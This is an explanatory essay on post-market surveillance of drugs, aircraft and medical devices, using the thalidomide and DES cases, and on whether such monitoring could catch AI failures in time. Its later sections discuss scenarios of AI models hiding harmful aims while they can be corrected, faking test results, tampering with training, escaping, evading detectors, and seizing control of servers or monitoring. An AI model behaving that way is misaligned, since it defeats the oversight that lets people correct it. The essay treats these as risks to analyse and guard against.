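# Post-market surveillance of drugs, aircraft and medical devices, and whether it could catch AI failures in time

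## What post-market surveillance is, and why some failures appear only after release

Post-market surveillance means collecting and acting on evidence of harm from a product after its release. Regulators, manufacturers, doctors, hospitals and airlines take part. They need it because tests before release involve far fewer people, over far less time, than ordinary use does. Drugs, aircraft and medical devices have long-established surveillance systems, and people now disagree about whether the same approach could catch AI failures. Much of the system for drugs dates from the aftermath of the sedative thalidomide.

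### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in late 1957 under the name Contergan and advertised it as completely harmless. Doctors soon found that it also relieved morning sickness. Vargesson (2015) reports in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that it was sold in 46 countries. The drug damages an embryo if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation. The best-known result is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, but it can also harm the ears, eyes, heart and other organs.

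On 4 May 1961, the Sydney obstetrician William McBride delivered a baby with phocomelia, the first he had seen at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. A second followed twenty days later and a third on 8 June. McBride checked the mothers' case notes, found that thalidomide was the only drug all three had taken, and on 13 June persuaded the hospital to stop using it. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, he also told the Australian representatives of Distillers, the British licensee, and twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test the drug on animals. The professor thought the evidence was too weak to justify the expense. Distillers in Britain received the news on 21 November, more than five months after the hospital stopped using the drug.

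West Germany had far more cases and took longer to link them to the drug. A Munich gynaecologist described a case in 1959 and could find nothing like it in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. By August 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that such defects had risen tenfold in his city. When he asked one parent about drugs taken during the pregnancy, the parent listed ten but not Contergan. That same month, five of the 20 case histories held by another paediatrician, Weicker, mentioned Contergan. He dropped the idea that it was the cause because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births.

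In a 1992 lecture, excerpted in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz*, Lenz said he first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961 and telephoned Grünenthal on 16 November. He then spent ten days arguing with the firm, health authorities and experts before the drug came off the German market, largely because of press reports. Thalidomide had harmed some 10,000 children by the time Germany and several other countries removed it in 1961 and 1962, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Vargesson adds that as many as 40% of babies with severe damage died in infancy, and that the true total cannot be known because of miscarriages and stillbirths.

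The doctors detected the harm partly because the injury was so unusual. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that it affected 0.17% of Hamburg newborns, while other malformations had not become more frequent. McBride put the ordinary rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5%. If thalidomide had caused more cases of a familiar defect, the total would have risen from 1.5% to roughly 1.7%, and an obstetrician who saw three cases would have noticed nothing unusual.

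### The basic terms, and who keeps watch

Each of McBride's three deliveries was an adverse event, which is a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Together they formed a signal, which is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm. To turn a count of harms into a rate, an investigator also needs the exposure, which is the amount of use, measured in patients, doses, flights, miles or queries. Nobody will ever know how many women took thalidomide, because doctors handed out free samples.

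Detection delay is the time between when a failure first occurs and when someone able to act learns of it. The first child injured by thalidomide was born on 25 December 1956, before the drug's launch, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought samples home. The delay from that birth to Lenz's telephone call to the company was four years and almost eleven months.

Passive surveillance means waiting for people to send in reports. Its main weakness is under-reporting, the share of harms that never reach the reporting system. Active surveillance means searching records of use for harms, whether or not anyone has reported them. Lenz had to do something similar by going from door to door, as Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes.

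National regulators lead the monitoring of drugs after release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects adverse event reports from doctors, patients and companies, and companies must pass on any they receive. In 2026 the FDA began to merge its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products into one Adverse Event Monitoring System. It had handled about 6 million reports a year across the old databases, according to Practical Neurology. A regulator can also order a study of a drug after its approval, called a Phase IV study. The World Health Organization (WHO), which runs an international monitoring programme for national drug-safety centres, calls all this work pharmacovigilance.

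In aviation, the authority that certifies a design, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, also monitors it in service, and manufacturers and airlines must report certain defects. A separate body, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Aviation also has systems for reporting near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a design is at fault, the certifying authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft.

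Manufacturers are responsible for much of the surveillance of medical devices. European Union law requires them to systematically collect information about their devices in use and to report serious incidents to a national authority. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals send reports to the FDA, which can also require follow-up studies. The usual remedy is a recall, which means removing or correcting a product already sold or in use.

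### Why tests before release miss failures

WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* explains that clinical trials study a fairly small number of selected people for a short time, and that some side effects emerge only with long use by a mixed population that includes people with other diseases.

*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. For about half of them, fewer than 1,000 people had taken at least one dose before approval. The yearly median fell from about 1,900 people in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward. Over the whole period, the median was 333 people for the 176 rare-disease medicines and 1,787 for the other 322.

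Trials are also short. For drugs taken long-term for diseases that are not life-threatening, the international guideline, unchanged since 1995, recommends testing on at least 1,000 people, with 300 of them followed for six months and 100 for a year. It gives no reason for those thresholds. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 54% of the 154 medicines for chronic conditions outside the rare-disease group met the six-month recommendation, but the public documents gave no six-month figure for another 37%. Regulators know about the gap, and 82% of the 498 medicines came to market with extra safety monitoring already planned.

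How much can a clean trial rule out? Suppose each patient has the same probability p of suffering some harm, independently of the others. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm at all:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

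p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n patients has the event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. If ten million people then take the drug, the trial result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 10,000 cases of liver failure. The median European medicine outside the rare-disease group is tested on 1,787 people, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 600. For the median rare-disease medicine, the bound is 1 in 111.

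The bound is weaker for any subgroup, because only the people in that subgroup count towards n. Trials therefore often miss interactions with other products. Suppose 2% of those 1,787 people also took a particular blood-pressure pill. If none of those 36 people had a bad reaction, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 12 for the combination. A trial that excludes patients with other illnesses may include no such people.

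The rule also assumes that the investigators would have noticed the harm had it occurred. For thalidomide's effect on embryos, the useful sample size was zero. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before people took it. The early report on 300 patients had no comparison group and did not mention how long they took the drug. Better testing was possible at the time. The developer of meprobamate, another sedative, had mated treated rats and examined their young, and published the work in 1954. Distillers' chief pharmacologist gave thalidomide to pregnant animals only after the drug was withdrawn, and by April 1962 had produced rabbits with shortened forelegs. Thalidomide is therefore an imperfect example of a harm that testing could not show, although tests on rats might have misled investigators, since the drug more often killed rat fetuses than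 deformed them.

### Rare, delayed and concealed failures

A rare failure needs more people to reveal it. A delayed failure needs more time, and no number of people will substitute for that.

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, is the standard example of a drug whose harm took years to appear. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage, and continued to do so after studies in the 1950s showed that it did not work. The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* puts the number of American mothers and children exposed at 5 to 10 million. About 1 in 1,000 of the daughters developed clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina or cervix, roughly 40 times the usual risk, and the earliest patients were in their late teens and early twenties.

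Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, linked DES to the cancer with only eight patients. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who were born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages, and the two groups differed most in their use of DES. That year the FDA told American doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women, 31 years after they had begun. European doctors continued until 1978.

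By the rule of three, a study that followed 3,000 exposed daughters well into adulthood would probably have found at least one case, while a study that ended at delivery would have found none, even with three million mothers. The daughters may also face a higher risk later in life. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born in the DES years with women born earlier. The women born in the DES years had 112 cases at ages 60 to 64, against an expected 62, but no excess at ages 55 to 59. The study had no record of whose mother took the drug, only birth years, so the evidence for a late risk is only suggestive.

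In a concealed failure, evidence exists but does not reach the people who could act on it, because the maker withholds it or the product behaves differently under test. Thalidomide's damage to adults' nerves is also an example of this. From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with tingling and cold hands and feet. In October a neurologist, Voss, wrote to the firm about three patients with nerve damage. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". It later pressed another neurologist to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 more patients. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases. Whether the firm also knew early about the birth defects remains in dispute.

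Larger trials and longer follow-up do little against this kind of concealment, but evidence from a source the maker does not control can help. Voss described the cases at a congress, and a Scottish doctor published four more in the *British Medical Journal* in December 1960. Such reports of a lesser harm helped alert Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing thalidomide, who held up its American approval until the far worse birth defects came to light. As a result, the United States largely avoided those defects.

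### Harm before the remedy

A single sum ties these quantities together:

harm before the remedy = failure rate × exposure per day × delay in days × harm per failure

The failure rate and the exposure must use the same unit, such as patients or flights. The delay runs from the first failure until the remedy takes effect, so it includes the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do, and get the remedy to users. If a drug injures 1 in 1,000 patients and 10,000 new patients start it each day, it injures ten people a day. It will have injured 1,000 people if the remedy takes effect after 100 days, and about 14,600 if that takes four years.

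The same sum gives a rough estimate of the harm from delay in the thalidomide case. Some 10,000 children were harmed over the 1,800 days between the first affected birth and the German withdrawal, or five or six a day. At that average, about 900 children were harmed in the 166 days between the Sydney hospital's decision and the German withdrawal. The true figure could be well above or below that, since sales varied over time and by country, and three cases in one hospital might not have persuaded a regulator even if one had been monitoring such reports. Some delay was also unavoidable because about eight months pass between the dangerous weeks of pregnancy and the birth. For any delayed harm, the sum has to include injuries that have been caused but have not yet appeared, because stopping the product does not help people who have already taken it.

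The same arithmetic applies to an AI model. If a developer tests it on 3,000 cases and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. A popular model can reach a billion uses far sooner than a drug can reach ten million patients, so each day of delay can allow many more failures.

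## The case that AI failures can be found and corrected after release

People who expect post-market surveillance to work for AI think that someone will notice most failures when models are in use, that the early failures will be small, and that developers and regulators will have time to fix the problems. Some would rely mainly on this surveillance, while others want a regulator to approve the most powerful models before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.

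The best-known argument for dealing with AI's failures as they appear is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. It may transform the economy, but they expect that to take decades, because companies, professions and laws change slowly, and they expect people to stay in control throughout. They also expect accidents, and think that developers and the organisations that use AI should have the main responsibility for preventing them, while regulation should fill the gaps that market pressure leaves.

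Slow adoption limits daily exposure to a failure, and so the harm it can do before someone corrects it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. That claim is harder to defend now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, though four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line.

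Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to give early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving their own successors. The same condition applies to any argument that relies on slow adoption.

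### What only use reveals

The American software company Epic sells hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the model's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, this input predicts sepsis well because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection. But it isn't yet available when the tool is supposed to warn the doctor. A larger test of the same kind would not have helped, since every extra record would have included the same information.

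The other examples are weaker evidence. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to send more than a handful of messages. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Ordinary use exposed both problems, but a more imaginative tester would probably have found them before release.

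OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models and uses the problems people run into to correct later ones, on the theory that society also adapts gradually. *Algorithmovigilance, Lessons From Pharmacovigilance* proposes adapting drug-safety monitoring to AI in healthcare, and perhaps beyond it, because incidents after deployment are fairly common despite the attention to evaluation.

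*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, contains the most detailed plan of this kind. It recommends a government system for reporting adverse events from AI. Developers would have to report these events, and users could report them voluntarily. The system would start with a tightly defined set of harms, because serious reports get lost when the list is too broad, and officials would revise the list as reports came in. Agencies would receive the reports that concern the fields they already regulate.

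Bommasani and colleagues think incident reporting has an advantage over rules written in advance, because a regulator that defines an incident by its damage to life, property or finances can learn of dangers that nobody had thought to list. Reporting would also cost companies little, since they would report only when something had gone wrong. It would complement trials and large studies, not replace them.

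### The aviation precedent

An airline passenger's risk of dying in a crash is now well under a tenth of what it was in the early 1970s. Much of the improvement comes from investigating what goes wrong and correcting it. Investigators work out the cause of a crash from the wreckage and flight recorders, and manufacturers and regulators then change the design, maintenance or training for every aircraft of that type. Near misses add to the evidence, and NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration that makes it easier for pilots to admit mistakes that hurt nobody.

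Better engines, navigation and weather forecasting also made flying safer, so the fall in deaths was not due to surveillance alone. Incentives mattered too. Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation among the industries in which companies competed by cutting corners on safety, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of accidents. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead. The more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason, although a handful of companies is too few to prove it.

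The same essay gives a reason to doubt that aviation is a good precedent for all AI. When a car or an aircraft crashes, people can usually tell which product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds have done, even though billions of people have used them for years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the aviation precedent supports their case only for the uses that resemble transport.

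### Why AI may be easier to watch than drugs

No one knows how many people were exposed to thalidomide, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can count every query, keep a record of what the model did, and replace the model for all its users at once. OpenAI replaced a model this way in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it.

The rule of three can be used in reverse to estimate how quickly such records could reveal a failure. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, a reviewer who reads about 3/p conversations has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the reviewer would need to read about 300,000. A provider that handles ten million conversations a day and checks a random 1% of them would reach that number in three days. The failure would have happened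 about 300 times by then, but three days is far shorter than the delay of almost five years for thalidomide.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer, whether a person or another AI model, will recognise a failure when reading it. If a chatbot confidently recommends the wrong dose of a drug, a reviewer who does not know the right dose will miss the error, even though the log contains all of the advice.

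Much of the necessary technology already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models while they run, using evidence from four vendors. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, although that does not make them reliable enough for a regulator. The methods also depend on cooperation, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Further training of a finished model, known as fine-tuning, can remove the controls inside it. Models that people run on their own computers largely escape this kind of monitoring. Where a provider does hold logs of a model's use, searching them raises a privacy problem because they contain what users typed.

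### Small failures before large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system will have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down and have it redesigned, so a system with that flaw would never be put in charge of anything important.

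The Flash Crash of 2010 was a serious failure, but financial markets survived it. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and many people think automated trading played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

Amodei describes a similar sequence in AI, though he is less confident that anyone will react in time. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers, and it later backed laws that mainly required companies to disclose their tests and incidents. Its model Claude Mythos Preview then showed that the most capable models pose real risks to cybersecurity. Amodei takes this as a warning that biological risks may follow. He wants binding rules and thinks policymakers are at least a year behind.

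A model that behaved well in minor tasks to gain access to major ones would defeat this kind of screening. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to test it, and put safeguards outside it. The essay offers little evidence on how well those methods work.

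If a serious failure arrives without warning, they want society to be able to absorb it, which they call resilience. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), gives the example of the worms that spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster, and paid people who reported new ones, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Resilience reduces the harm from each failure, so it helps even when detection is slow.

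### Approval first, with surveillance behind it

Drug regulation combines a test before release with surveillance after it. A company must persuade the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. This requirement also gives the company a reason to complete its studies, because it needs approval to sell. Once the drug is on sale, the company may lose income by looking for harm. Grünenthal was already selling thalidomide when it denied knowing of any nerve damage.

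Amodei wants a gate of this kind for frontier AI, and compares today's AI to cars, aircraft and drugs. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be independently tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model failed to meet the standard. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly, and these reports could justify reversing a release.

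Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed controls that begin before release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.

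Amodei also wants a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days. Drug regulation has no close equivalent, because a drug in a laboratory cannot design the next one. Surveillance of public use would not detect what an AI model does inside the company that built it, and it can do a great deal there.

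### Objections to a gate

The most common complaint about requiring approval before release is delay. Amodei himself says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, which is longer than AI took to go from writing incoherent code to writing most of the code at the companies that develop it. An approval process that slow would hold back each model until it was obsolete, and any good the model might have done would be lost. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

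Supporters of requiring approval before release can reply that much of a drug trial is spent waiting to see what happens to patients, while a tester can give an AI model thousands of problems in an afternoon. This is a good answer for abilities such as writing malicious code, but not for harms that build up in users over months, which a quick test would miss just as a short drug trial would.

Critics also doubt the tests themselves. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a model could do, so a pass might give false reassurance. Automated tests can be far larger than drug trials. If a model passes a million tests without a failure, the rule of three puts its true failure rate below about 3 in a million, provided that the tests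 resemble real use. At that rate, a billion uses could still produce 3,000 failures. Testing before release can therefore stop a model that fails often in ways the testers thought of, but surveillance has to deal with rare or unforeseen failures.

Others suspect that leading companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences would leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one popular model could affect everything built on it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposed law would let the government block a model only if it threatened more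 than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Smaller threats would be left to surveillance after release. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

Amodei answers that voluntary restraint cannot work, because one defecting company is enough to endanger the public. The companies' own safety policies support him. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of them use phrases such as "may consider" about steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final decision. This is a strong argument against self-regulation, but a weaker answer to the worry about regulatory capture, since a rich company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new rival can. A threshold based on computing power would spare small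 developers that cost, but it would also miss some dangerous models, because developers can get more out of a smaller model by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restrictions on release in principle. They argue that such restrictions respond to harms that have not happened, and burden the company that makes a tool when someone else misuses it. They also say the restrictions stop working within months, as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. The argument about misuse is weak when the product itself fails, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that developers are among those chiefly responsible for preventing accidents. They also accept some checks before release, and regard voluntary evaluations as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

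### What both versions take for granted

Whether or not an AI system needs approval before release, a user, a doctor or a tester must recognise that something has gone wrong and connect it to the system. That is easy when a car crashes, but hard when a hiring model rejects slightly too many good candidates, because each candidate sees only their own rejection.

Correcting AI failures after release also requires the first serious failure to be small enough to survive. Even the worst plane crashes killed hundreds of people but left investigators, regulators and the rest of the fleet in place, so the aviation industry could learn from them. Amodei expects the comparison with aircraft to hold only for now. He writes that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an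 AI agent that escapes and copies itself, but they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk. They mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

Finally, the damage must be reversible, or someone must at least be able to stop it from growing. Bommasani and colleagues, who make the fullest case for reporting adverse events, also warn that powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms". A provider can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but that will not recover data the model has already helped someone steal, or delete a copy running on someone else's computer.

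## The case that surveillance comes too late for the worst failures

Post-market surveillance works only if people survive a failure and can still fix the product. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that this will be true of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a powerful enough AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone, so its makers could not use the failure to improve the next version. He thinks ordinary science could solve the problem in a century with unlimited retries. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

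As it bears on surveillance, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures allow no correction afterwards.
2. Good behaviour in weaker AI systems does not establish that stronger ones will behave well.
3. A capable system with aims of its own has reason to behave well while people can still stop it.
4. The first clear adverse event may therefore be the irreversible one.

### Why a shorter delay does not help

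The earlier sum for harm before the remedy left out the first failure itself, which made no real difference for thalidomide. The delay begins with that failure, so even an instant remedy comes after it. If h is the harm from one failure, the fuller version is:

harm before the remedy = h + (failure rate × exposure per day × delay in days × h)

Thalidomide's first failure harmed one child, and the delay in withdrawing the drug led to harm to about 10,000 more, so halving the delay would have roughly halved the total. If a single failure kills everyone, cutting the delay from four years to a minute would save nobody, because no one would be left to protect.

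People can still reduce the chance that the failure happens at all. If each use independently has a probability p of causing it, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or roughly np when np is small. To keep that chance at 1% over a billion uses, p would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 billion tests without a failure to show this, which is 300 times the number of uses.

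Even that assumes failures are independent and the tests resemble real use. Copies of one model share their training, so if one has a harmful aim, the others probably do too, and they may all act on it in circumstances that no test reproduced.

Surveillance can still prevent the worst failure if a near miss comes first and the remedy takes effect in time.

### Failures that allow no correction

Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first time an AI system is in a position where nobody could correct its failure afterwards. One of his examples is an AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), disagrees with much of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* but accepts this part. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that there is a good chance powerful AI systems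 will permanently disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because a drinker killed by poison could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. Critical tries are therefore a concern only if failure is reasonably likely, which for AI systems depends on how hard it is to give them safe motives.

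Carlsmith also distinguishes several ways AI systems could take over. A single system might be able to do it alone, and he thinks people should prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. A coordinated group is harder to rule out, because the defence against one powerful AI will probably include other AIs, which could join it. Systems might also seize power separately. People might be unable to respond if many did so within a short time, perhaps because a war gave them all the same opportunity. Surveillance would be more useful if the attempts were spread over a long period, because people could notice and correct each one.

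A way of sending corrections can itself fail. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars that could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA permanently lost contact with the lander, so it could not send a fix. An AI provider can also make corrections after release, by replacing a model on its own servers, but only as long as the model has not gained control of the servers or the monitoring.

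Some critics doubt that there is a single point of no return. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a ladder. A commenter replied that failures people can learn from still differ from failures that kill the observer, even if AI moves smoothly from one to the other. That distinction is correct, but it does not show that AI will ever reach the lethal failures. A 2025 review in Lawfare says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

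### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Developers can safely test an AI only before it is able to kill them, but its good behaviour has to last after that. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, compares this to testing how a co-worker, Bob, would behave as dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his restraint is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing it had real power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would recognise real power, and they need to know how the more capable one would behave.

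Tests can also miss a failure in a machine with no aims. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that no test on Earth would have fully reproduced those conditions, and that NASA understood the probe far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. This makes the premise plausible, but one lost probe does not show how often tests will miss failures in AI.

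Christiano replies that developers don't have to make one enormous leap, because they can keep training and correcting a system as its abilities grow. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies this to OpenAI's models, arguing that the methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to manage the step from about GPT-5.2. It adds that capability had not yet jumped sharply, even though companies already used AI heavily in their own research.

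A commenter on that essay described how gradual gains in capability could lead to a sudden rise in danger. In the scenario, several models in a row seem harmless, and the developer is fairly sure it would notice any scheming. The next model is only slightly more capable, but that is enough for it to fake its test results, tamper with later training and escape.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, thinks the dispute is about how much people can learn from weaker AI systems. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, Marks wrote that each level of AI capability carries some risk of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can substantially reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten such levels and each has a 10% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then about 65%. If earlier work cuts the risk at each level to 1%, the chance falls to just under 10%. Yudkowsky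 agrees that people can learn from weaker systems, but doesn't think they will learn enough. Nobody has measured how much of that learning carries over to a superintelligence, and it can't be worked out from his historical examples.

### Behaving well while people can intervene

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could have aims its makers did not choose, because training rewards what a model does and developers have no reliable way to select the motive behind it. A model might do well because it shares its makers' goals, or because doing well helps it pursue some other goal later. A model of the second kind would lose its chance to pursue that goal if it revealed itself while people could still retrain it.

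A clean record is evidence of good motives only if a model with bad motives would sometimes fail a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is waiting for a chance to misbehave, and that such a model passes every test. A trustworthy model would pass them all too, so after a million clean tests the chance is still 10%. If a model with bad motives instead failed one in every 1,000 tests on average, the chance that it would pass 10,000 tests would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and a clean record would be strong evidence of good motives. The value of surveillance therefore depends on how often such a model slips up, which may fall as models become more capable.

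Christiano doubts that an AI could lie in wait for long, because companies constantly train models to do impressive things and training would weed out any model that held back. This is a good argument against hidden abilities but a weaker one against hidden aims, because a model can do its best in training and still have other aims. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, models with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training to keep their influence.

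*AGI Ruin* also offers a guess that deception will appear about midway among the problems that superintelligence will bring. If so, about half of the other problems will first appear after deception does, when the AI may already be hiding them. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in weaker systems first. If they solve it, they can study the other problems without the AI hiding them, and if they don't, the other problems hardly matter, because deception alone would be fatal.

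All this assumes that the system has lasting aims, can tell when it is being tested, and is competent enough to hold back. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* warned that Anthropic's checks for harmful aims rely largely on its models being unable to hide such aims, and that this assumption is becoming less safe.

### Visible failures and hidden ones

In an earlier comment on Christiano's essay, Marks gave the most hopeful reply, which is that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, "giving us some chances to iterate". Clara Collier, whose review of the book is quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, also thinks that people will get more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

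But people can correct only the failures they see. A model might have 100 flaws, of which 90 show up in ordinary use and 10 would appear only if nobody could stop it. If the developer fixes the 90, reports of trouble stop and the model's record looks perfect, but the 10 flaws that matter most remain. Training can make this worse. Yudkowsky warns that penalising a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought partly reduces bad thoughts and partly produces ones that the detector misses.

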